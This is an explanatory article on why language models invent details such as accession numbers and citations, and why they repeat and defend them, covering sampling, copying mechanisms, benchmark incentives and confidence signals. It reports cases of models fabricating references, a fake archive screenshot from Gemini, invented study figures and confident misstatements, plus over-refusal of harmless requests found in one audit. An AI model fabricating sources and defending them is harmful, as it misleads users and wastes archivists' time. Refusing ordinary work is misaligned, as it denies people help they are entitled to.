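# Why language models repeat and defend details they have invented

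## What does it mean for an invented detail to stay consistent?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Much of their output is accurate, but they also invent details, such as a paper nobody wrote or a catalogue number no archive issued. Most researchers call these errors hallucinations, though some prefer confabulations. In a long document, the model often repeats an invented detail in several places, bases further statements on it, and confirms it when a reader asks.

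In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used research archive, warned about references that chatbots had made up (Library Learning Space, 2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* says that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that have never existed. It adds that a reference nobody can find does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. A precise reference looks like proof that a document exists, so a reader who can't find it in the catalogue may well suspect the archive first.

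Vergano names two of the inventions in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Staff at the Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT now generates an estimated 15 percent of the reference questions they receive by email. Some of those questions cite unique primary documents, and Sarah Falls of the library explained that it is much harder to prove that these do not exist. The library expects to limit the time its staff spend on such searches. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, described the same difficulty in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*. She can show where an article would be if it were real and report that it is not there, but she cannot definitively prove that it does not exist.

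*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Across all the models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that does not exist, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The experiment also contradicts the claim in the ICRC's notice that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, although 24 of the 26 models declined less than 3% of the time.

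### A made-up example

In a fictional case, a researcher asks a model to write a report on hospital admissions during heatwaves. In the methods section, the model writes that the analysis used a public dataset with the accession number EXAMPLE-A. (An accession number is the unique identifier a database gives to a record.) The model repeats EXAMPLE-A in a table heading, in the discussion, and in the data statement at the end, where authors tell readers how to obtain their data. The researcher asks whether the number is right. The model replies that it is, and that anyone can download the dataset under EXAMPLE-A.

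There is no such dataset. "EXAMPLE-A" is a placeholder for the kind of identifier a real repository would issue, typically a few letters followed by several digits.

A number of this kind can be false because it is invalid or because it belongs to a different work. The benchmark *CiteAudit* (2026) counts both errors as "identifier fabrication". Topaz and colleagues found clear instances of the second error. One model gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular adipose tissue with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, that led to a paper on orthodontics. So when the researcher looks up EXAMPLE-A, they need to check that the record is the one the report describes, not just that a record exists.

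### How the model writes the number

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An accession number usually takes several tokens. To choose the next token, the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it: the user's request, any documents the user has supplied, and everything the model has written so far. It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the context and repeats the process.

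In symbols, if the tokens of a text are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the probability of the whole text is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Each token depends on all the tokens before it, including the false ones.

Two settings affect which tokens the model draws. The random seed is the number that starts the random choices, so changing it can produce a different text from the same request. The other setting is temperature. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, explain that low temperatures hold the output to the most probable tokens, while higher ones bring more variety and more risk of error.

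Some arithmetic shows what this means for an accession number. Suppose that a model has learned the general form, letters followed by five digits, but has learned nothing about this particular dataset, and that it gives all ten digits an equal chance in each position. Every complete number then has a probability of 1 in 100,000. No candidate is at all likely, and yet if the model goes on writing in the expected form, one of them will appear on the page. Nothing in the cycle of prediction and sampling consults the repository. (Many chatbots can now search the web or a database, which puts real records into the context, but that is an addition to the cycle.)

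The chance that two separate runs produce the same number is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the candidates, Σpᵢ². If 100,000 candidates are equally likely, that chance is 1 in 100,000. Real models rarely spread probability so evenly. If one false number had a probability of 0.6, two runs would both produce it 36% of the time.

Once the model has written the number, the invented detail is part of the context. This point is the commitment, though the word does not imply intention. When the model reaches the table, it predicts the number from a context that includes a methods section containing EXAMPLE-A. The probability of writing EXAMPLE-A again can therefore be close to 1, even though it began as one candidate in 100,000. A new session starts with a fresh context that does not contain EXAMPLE-A.

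### Hallucination and confabulation

"Hallucination" is the more common but looser term. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is often defined as content "that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but has come to cover a vast array of failures.

Some clinicians object to calling a language model's invented details "hallucinations". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) therefore recommend "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect narrative details that the person producing them does not recognise as incorrect. De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for text, but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition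 systems that transcribe words nobody spoke. They limit the comparison to behaviour, since a language model has no memory of past events to lose.

Confabulation in patients does resemble the running example. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage. Henry says he has been married for four months, but he has been married for 30 years. When someone asks how he can have four children after so short a marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. The paper calls the four months a primary confabulation and the adoption a secondary one, because Henry produces it to defend the earlier claim. He is sincere throughout. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, such patients feel strongly that they are right and resist being confronted with the truth. A model's output can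 show the same resistance, but that is not evidence that the model feels it is right.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in a much narrower sense, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with identical instructions each time, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, describes a test for this, which is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes. The group's measure, semantic entropy, builds on that test by measuring how far the answers differ in meaning. The narrow usage has caught on among people who work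 on uncertainty. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated generations.

Clinicians don't require confabulations to be inconsistent. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* cites work in which some patients' confabulations are "coherent, internally consistent, and relatively commonplace". On the narrow definition, nobody can tell from EXAMPLE-A's report alone whether the number is a confabulation, because that depends on what the model would have written in another run. A false number that appeared in every run would not count as one, even if no source had ever contained it.

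A *confabulated detail* is a specific piece of false information, such as a number, name, citation or event, that the model produced without a source and presents as fact. It may or may not change from run to run, and experiments are needed to find out which.

### Three kinds of consistency

Calling an invented detail "consistent" can mean any of three things. The detail is consistent within a document if it stays the same wherever the document mentions it. It is consistent under questioning if the model keeps to it when a user asks about it in the same conversation. It is consistent across samples if the model gives it again when asked afresh, without access to its earlier answer.

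In one real case, an invented record stayed the same while its reference number changed. Lyn James, a family historian, was using Gemini to trace wills from a church court whose records are now at the National Archives in London. *My 'methodology' was a series of errors*, in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, describes the exchange. Gemini's output included a 1652 will for Francis Beaton, which James could not find in the catalogue. She asked for help, and Gemini supplied four different reference numbers from the same series of records, each belonging to another man's will. When she asked for an image of the search result, Gemini generated a fake screenshot of the archive's website, with another wrong number and a misspelling of "Archives". The will and the series stayed the same throughout. Only the item number changed, after James had challenged it and the context contained a reason to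 change it. When James asked where the image had come from, Gemini's reply stated only that an AI tool had generated it and that the reference numbers were unreliable. Gemini withdrew the will itself after her next question, about how it had located the record.

The magazine then asked Gemini for all such wills left by men named Beaton in seventeenth-century Dorset. Gemini listed five records with inaccurate references, none of them for Francis Beaton. The magazine worded its question differently from James, so this is only a rough test of consistency across samples, but the claim Gemini had maintained through most of a long conversation did not reappear outside it.

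Consistency under questioning depends heavily on what the user asks and how hard they press. The other two kinds need no user to press the point, and they combine in four ways:

| | Same across samples | Different across samples |
|---|---|---|
| **Same within the document** | EXAMPLE-A in all four places, and again in every new session, for instance because many web pages carry the same misprint | EXAMPLE-A in all four places; a new session puts EXAMPLE-B in all four |
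| **Different within the document** | EXAMPLE-A in the methods and EXAMPLE-B in the table, with the same pair in every new session, for instance because a much-copied source contradicts itself | EXAMPLE-A in the methods, EXAMPLE-B in the table and EXAMPLE-C in the data statement; a new session gives three other numbers |

The running example typically belongs in the top right-hand cell, because the number stays the same within one report but changes in the next. Its stability within the report is so far an inference from how generation works. The model writes the table, the discussion and the data statement after it has committed to the number, with EXAMPLE-A already in the context and nobody objecting to it.

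These measurements of variation across samples concern citations, not accession numbers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models the same requests for references three times each. Citations that a model gave in only one of the three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for citations that appeared in two or three runs. Naser concludes that invented references vary from run to run while real ones recur. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with similar results, in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave inconsistent author lists for papers they had invented but recalled real papers' authors accurately.

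This is well supported as a tendency, but Naser states it too absolutely. About one in nine of the recurring citations still matched nothing. Some of those may be real papers that the matching missed, since a check of 75 citations classed as hallucinated found 8 to be genuine. Others may be inventions that recur. The percentages also measure how often a repeated citation is real, not how often an invented one repeats. A string of arbitrary digits probably varies more than a title does, because a paper's topic narrows down its plausible titles but barely narrows down its accession number.

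### Slips, lies and false sources

A one-off slip looks different. If the researcher had supplied the correct accession number and the model had dropped a digit in the table, the other three mentions would contradict the table, and the researcher's notes would show which number was correct, but the report contains no correct version of EXAMPLE-A.

To lie deliberately, a speaker must believe one thing and assert another in order to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues exclude cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, because they attribute those cases to a different mechanism. A reader cannot tell from the printed number which mechanism produced it, and asking the model does not help much. Gemini's apology to James was worded as a confession and referred to guessed numbers and manufactured details. But the same process of prediction generated both the apology and the false references,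 so the apology is poor evidence of what had happened inside the model. Words such as "vouch" and "defend" are best read as descriptions of output.

When a model faithfully repeats a false source, the error comes from the source. If the researcher's notes had already contained EXAMPLE-A, the model would have copied them correctly. The same is true when a model repeats a mistake from its training data, the text it learned from. De Boer and colleagues call such a model "misinformed" and do not count the result as confabulation.

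This last boundary could become less clear, because the false references that Yin counted are now in print, where later models may learn them. Topaz and colleagues could look for signs of this because fifty of their passages came from papers published with a fabricated reference. When the models filled the same gaps, the references they fabricated were generally new. Their titles bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, with an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases.

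## Why does the model state the invented detail without a sign of doubt?

When the model first writes EXAMPLE-A, in the methods section, it has no earlier mention to copy, yet the sentence reads exactly as it would if the number were real. One reason is that the text shows which digits the model produced but not how probable they were. Another is that developers have trained and tested models in ways that favour giving an answer over leaving a gap.

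For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to reply only if it knew, and to give just the day and month. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Nothing in the replies suggested that the model was choosing among many dates. The team published a revised version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). One part of the argument is about how models learn, and the other is about how developers score them.

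### Facts that follow no pattern

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. It picks up regular patterns, such as spelling, grammar and the layout of a reference. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training text well will still produce some false statements, even if every statement in that text is true. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task. Take an equal mix of true statements and random, plausible false ones, and sort them. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The proof then shows that

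error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's output that is false. |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

If nothing distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, sorting them is no better than chance, so the sorting error rate is 1/2 and the first term on the right is 1. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes |V|/|E| small. A five-digit accession number has 99,999 wrong values, so the fraction is smaller still. A pretrained model that had learned only the form of such numbers would get nearly all of them wrong.

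To work out how many facts are like this, the theory uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears so often in the training text.

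References show a similar pattern. Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer-science papers and checked each by hand in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*. Nineteen did not exist. Among the other 81, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the model's details matched the real ones (a correlation of 0.75), and above about 1,000 citations the match was almost word for word. Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in the training text, and the study tested only one model in one field.

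Rarity does not explain all of these mistakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that most publications appear in many places, including personal web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so models should make few mistakes about them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Accession numbers probably fit the rarity argument better, since some may appear only in the repository and in the paper that announced the data.

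The proof also applies only to pretrained models. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the research, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Developers could teach models to decline during the training after pretraining that makes them useful assistants, yet assistants still guess.

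### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its scoring guide suggests that admitting ignorance may earn less than a fair answer containing an invented detail.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. With no penalty for errors, a guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, which is better than the zero for declining. If a wrong answer costs one point, the expected score becomes 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, and declining is better. In general, with a chance p of being right and a penalty L, a guess is worth

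p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess with a 20% chance | Guessing pays only above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as in *Nature*.)

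If a test does not penalize wrong answers, guessing a real dataset's accession number has a higher expected score than leaving the space blank, even if the guess has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. A penalty of a hundredth of a point would reverse that. In the running example, the dataset does not exist, so the guess cannot be right, but without a penalty it scores the same as a blank.

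Ranking models by accuracy can favor those that guess over those that decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines.

Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The wrong and declined shares were calculated by subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

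| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

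The experiment shows what the scores reward, but not that the scores caused any particular model to invent things. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do so indirectly, because developers use them when choosing data, designs and training methods. That is plausible, but other factors must matter too, because models that face much the same tests behave very differently. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions in the table and Gemini 3 Pro almost none. Some developers have also begun to count errors. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with that model in 2026, uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

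Models also decline to answer more often when the question states the penalty for an error. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty to 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. These models evidently contain some rough information about which answers are likely to be wrong, but their ordinary replies make little use of it. The adjustment was still too small. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

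### Why an identifier leaves no room for a hedge

Accession numbers appear in thousands of papers with the same few letters, the same number of digits and the same surrounding phrases, so a model learns this pattern very easily. The digits themselves are almost impossible to learn because they follow no rule that would let the model work out one record's number from another's.

Entropy makes the contrast visible. It measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

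H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

When one token is nearly certain, the entropy is close to 0 bits. When ten digits are equally likely, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In a sentence that gives a dataset's accession number, the entropy could be near zero through the standard wording and the number's opening letters, rise to about 3.3 bits at each of its five digits, and drop again at the full stop. (Treating the digits as equally likely is again a simplification, and many models handle digits in groups.) A digit that had a probability of 0.1 looks the same on the page as one that had a probability of 0.99.

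The format also gives the model no way to express doubt where it is least certain. After three digits of an accession number, the training text almost always continues with a fourth digit, and hardly ever with "probably" or "if I remember correctly". A writer unsure of a date can give a vaguer one. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less useful but true. An accession number has no vaguer version, because half of one identifies nothing. The model could leave a marked gap or write that it does not have the number, but it would have to do so before starting on the digits, and by then it may already have written "under accession number".

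Allowing a model to leave blanks does not always stop it from inventing details. Niimi asked for each reference as a form with separate fields for author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages, and told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure. GPT-4.1 still invented 19 papers. One that Niimi prints has authors, a title and a journal but no volume or page numbers, so the model may have used the blanks only for small details of a paper it had made up. Niimi describes the prompt as effectively ruling out "I don't know", because it also demanded five records per topic and no explanation. If the model had only three papers to offer, it had no obvious way to say so.

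### Uncertainty inside the model and confidence in its words

"Confidence" can mean how a model spreads its probability, how definite its wording is, or the figure it gives when someone asks how sure it is, and these can disagree. In the simplest case, the model is uncertain internally but its text leaves the uncertainty out. In the running example, the model may spread its probability widely across possible digits while its wording is completely definite.

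A model is sometimes wrong even when its probabilities show little uncertainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, which they took as a sign that it knew the answer. They then asked the same questions after a new introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students take a test on which it is better to guess than to leave an answer blank. With these introductions, the models answered some of the questions incorrectly.

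The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. The same questions also tended to produce confident errors under both introductions, much more often than chance would predict, so these errors were not just random noise. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them more confident in their errors. About 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-following version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

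Simhi and colleagues deliberately chose introductions that provoked errors, so their percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. They also studied facts that the model could recall, which excludes the number of a dataset that does not exist. The lesson for EXAMPLE-A is that a model's answer can be false even when its internal uncertainty is low.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal that marks missing knowledge. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at once. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, one component was active mainly on known names and another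 mainly on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the "known" component, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a film called "20 Angry Men" activated the "unknown" one.

They then changed the strength of these components. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the smallest model declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and it also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented facts about him when they strengthened the "known" component. This is good evidence that the components help cause the behaviour. However, strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

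Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Anthropic describes declining to answer as the model's default behaviour. Recognising a name can switch this default off, and IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that this sometimes happens when it should not. Lindsey and colleagues call such cases "misfires" and link them to hallucinations.

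Something similar could happen with EXAMPLE-A. A report on heatwaves might name a real repository and describe a familiar kind of study. Recognising those could suppress the model's tendency to decline, even though it has no information about this particular dataset. This is an inference because these experiments used names of people, films and the like, not accession numbers.

Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal an invention. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested four open models, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Their questions included common facts, true facts that sound unlikely (wombat droppings are cube-shaped), and prompts that invited a plausible invention, such as a question about a syndrome with a made-up name. After each answer they asked, "How confident are you in this answer?" The models reported moderate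 confidence in correct answers and the highest confidence in plausible inventions.

Mason and Anand use the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well stated confidence separates correct answers from fabrications. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen fabrication, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means that it is perfect. The four models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the fabrication had the higher stated confidence in roughly two pairs out of three. Relying on stated confidence to pick the correct answer would therefore have been worse than guessing.

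The result needs repeating on other models before anyone relies on it, because these four had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The correct answers and the fabrications also came from different types of question, so the models may have been responding partly to how the question sounded. True but odd facts, for example, could have lowered the stated confidence for correct answers. The paper's main text gives the range of scores but no figures for each type of question. Mason and Anand suggest that models learn to sound confident because training rewards fluent text, but they did not test that explanation.

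They also measured entropy, which did better. Over 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, it separated knowable from unknowable questions with an AUC of 0.757. Citations were an exception, because the models produced fabricated ones with lower entropy than real ones. This may be because a plausible author and year are easy to write, while the details of a real paper are harder to retrieve. An arbitrary string of digits should have higher entropy than a common surname, but the study did not test accession numbers. Entropy also measures the model's uncertainty only at the moment of writing, and it can fall close to zero once the number is in the context.

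### How common invention is in current models

Kalai and colleagues describe a substantial decline in invented details since the early models, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6. But the rates depend heavily on the task. The four models in the SimpleQA table were wrong on 28% to 47% of questions, though that test is deliberately hard, and not every wrong answer is an invention. Models released in 2026 still invent details outright, as Topaz and colleagues found with missing references.

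Giving models an easy way to decline helps some of them far more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which researchers asked 57 models to classify 200 bacteria with invented names and allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models still classified a third of the names. GPT-5-nano classified 0.5% of them, while Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, classified 92%. GPT-5-nano is a small version of GPT-5, so a model need not be large to decline when it has no information about a name.

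Researchers have also searched for fabrications with a tool called SURF. Given a description of a failure, SURF tries many prompts, has another model score the replies, and concentrates on the prompts that trigger the failure most reliably. In a 2026 audit, researchers used it to check four Claude models against the principles Anthropic publishes for its models' behaviour. In three of them, most of the confirmed violations were fabrications: 77% of 93 for Opus 4.5, 75% of 88 for Opus 4.6 and 72% of 106 for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 more often refused harmless requests or gave one-sided answers on political topics.

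These percentages are shares of the failures that SURF found, not of all replies. The auditors saw a conflict between their result and Sonnet 4.6's system card, which reports that hallucination is improving. Both can be true, because a model could invent details less often overall while inventions still make up most of its remaining failures.

One case from the audit shows how definite such an invention can look. A prompt asked Opus 4.5 to calculate the ratio of two kinds of immune cell from a study's data, but supplied no data. The model replied with a table giving 45.8% for one kind, 21.2% for the other and a correctly calculated ratio of 2.16, and attributed the figures to "the study".

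## Why does the detail return unchanged later in the document?

After the methods section, the model can copy EXAMPLE-A from its context, which is far easier than arriving at the same invention twice.

### How likely the model is to copy the number

Suppose that EXAMPLE-A stands for a number with six digits and that the model has no information about any of them. With about 3.3 bits of entropy for each digit, the whole number carries

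6 × log₂ 10 ≈ 20 bits,

which corresponds to a million equally likely numbers. If the model had to write the table heading without access to the methods section, its chance of producing the same number again would be one in a million.

With the methods section in the context, the chance is very different. Suppose the model now gives a probability of 0.999 to each digit that matches the first mention. It then reproduces all six with a probability of

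0.999⁶ ≈ 0.994.

If the other nine digits share the remaining 0.001 probability equally, the uncertainty in the whole number falls from about 20 bits to about 0.09 bits. It falls only because the wording of the report has become more predictable, since the model has no new information about the dataset.

The 0.999 figure is only an example, and small changes to it matter in a long document. The table gives the chance that every later mention matches the first, assuming copying errors are independent.

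| Probability of copying each digit | One later mention | Three later mentions | Fifty later mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 0.999 | 99.4% | 98% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 15% | almost 0% |

The report in the running example mentions the number three more times. If the model repeats each digit unchanged with probability 0.999, there is a 98% chance that all four mentions agree.

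The model copies an invented accession number by the same computation it would use for a genuine one supplied by the researcher. It needs this ability to write a correct report, because readers can't find a real dataset if its number changes between the methods section and the data statement. A developer who weakened copying to stop false numbers from spreading would also introduce errors into real ones.

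Training on ordinary text also gives models a lot of practice at repeating earlier text. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training dataset, also appear in the roughly 4,000 tokens before them. Many of these are presumably common words, but names, dates and reference numbers recur too.

### How a model finds and repeats earlier text

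Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which give a weight to each earlier token and carry information from the most heavily weighted ones to the current position.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialise in continuing repeated patterns. If the context contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads play a major part in how models use their context.

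Take an accession number that contains the digits 4, 0 and 7 in that order. The model has written the full number in the methods section and has just written 4 and 0 in the table heading. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a mechanism with two layers, which would work on this number as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer stores, at each token's position, information about the token just before it. The position of the 7 in the methods section therefore carries the information that a 0 came before it.
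2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, 0, with this stored information. It finds a match at the 7 in the methods section and gives that position the most weight.
3. The induction head raises the probability of 7, and the model very probably writes it.
4. The 7 becomes the current token, and the same steps supply the digit after it.

A single layer could not do this, because the 7 in the methods section and the 0 in the table heading initially share no information.

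This simple version would fail on a number containing two 0s followed by different digits. Matching one token would leave two candidates, so the model would have to match a longer stretch of text. Real models evidently do more than the two-step version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with more layers.

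The induction head has no step that checks whether the earlier text was true. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls its algorithm "content-agnostic" because it works as well on a random string of tokens as on "Marie Curie". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) even uses random strings to find these heads, by repeating the strings and measuring how strongly each head attends to the token that should come next. An invented accession number is much like one of those strings, so an induction head can copy it as easily as a real one. Other parts of a model could still make it less likely to repeat a doubtful number.

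The strongest early evidence came from very small models. Olsson and colleagues studied models with one to three layers and found that induction heads appeared abruptly during training, just as the models became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads made the models worse at this. For large models, their evidence was mostly behavioural.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports later experiments that directly tested two larger open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Blocking the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads reduced performance on pattern-matching tasks almost as much as removing those heads.

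But induction heads are only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight of the small open models it examined, and removing the strongest head made copying worse. Removing the MLP block in the same layer, a component that processes each position separately, hurt copying about as much or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers removed heads one after another, starting with those that copied least. Copying ability declined almost linearly from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute something.

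Another group, the retrieval heads, matters more when the new sentence does not repeat the old wording. For example, the methods section might include "accession number EXAMPLE-A", while the data statement begins "Readers can download the admissions data from". The model then has to find the number by what it refers to. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes induction heads, which respond to local repetition of tokens, from retrieval heads, which copy a relevant passage from far back in the context to answer a query. The paper cites work in which disabling retrieval heads sharply reduced accuracy on facts in long contexts, while disabling other heads did not.

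*DySCO* (2026) notes that retrieval heads make up less than 5% of all heads. A retrieval head could supply the start of EXAMPLE-A in the data statement, and induction heads could help with the rest. This explanation of which heads do what is an inference, and these experiments did not use invented accession numbers.

### How often false references return in a conversation

The calculation above assumes that the text requires the number again, but in a conversation the next question may not require it. *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark that Fan, Delsad and colleagues released in February 2026, measured how often false references return when a user asks follow-up questions.

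The study used 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers drew on little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000. After each answer, a second language model wrote a natural follow-up question as the user. Every conversation had three turns, and the model being tested could read all the earlier turns. Its instructions required in-text citations for factual claims.

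For subjects other than programming, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. An automated judge then searched the web, opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each reference existed with correct details and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In a test on about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on references and 88% of the time on content.

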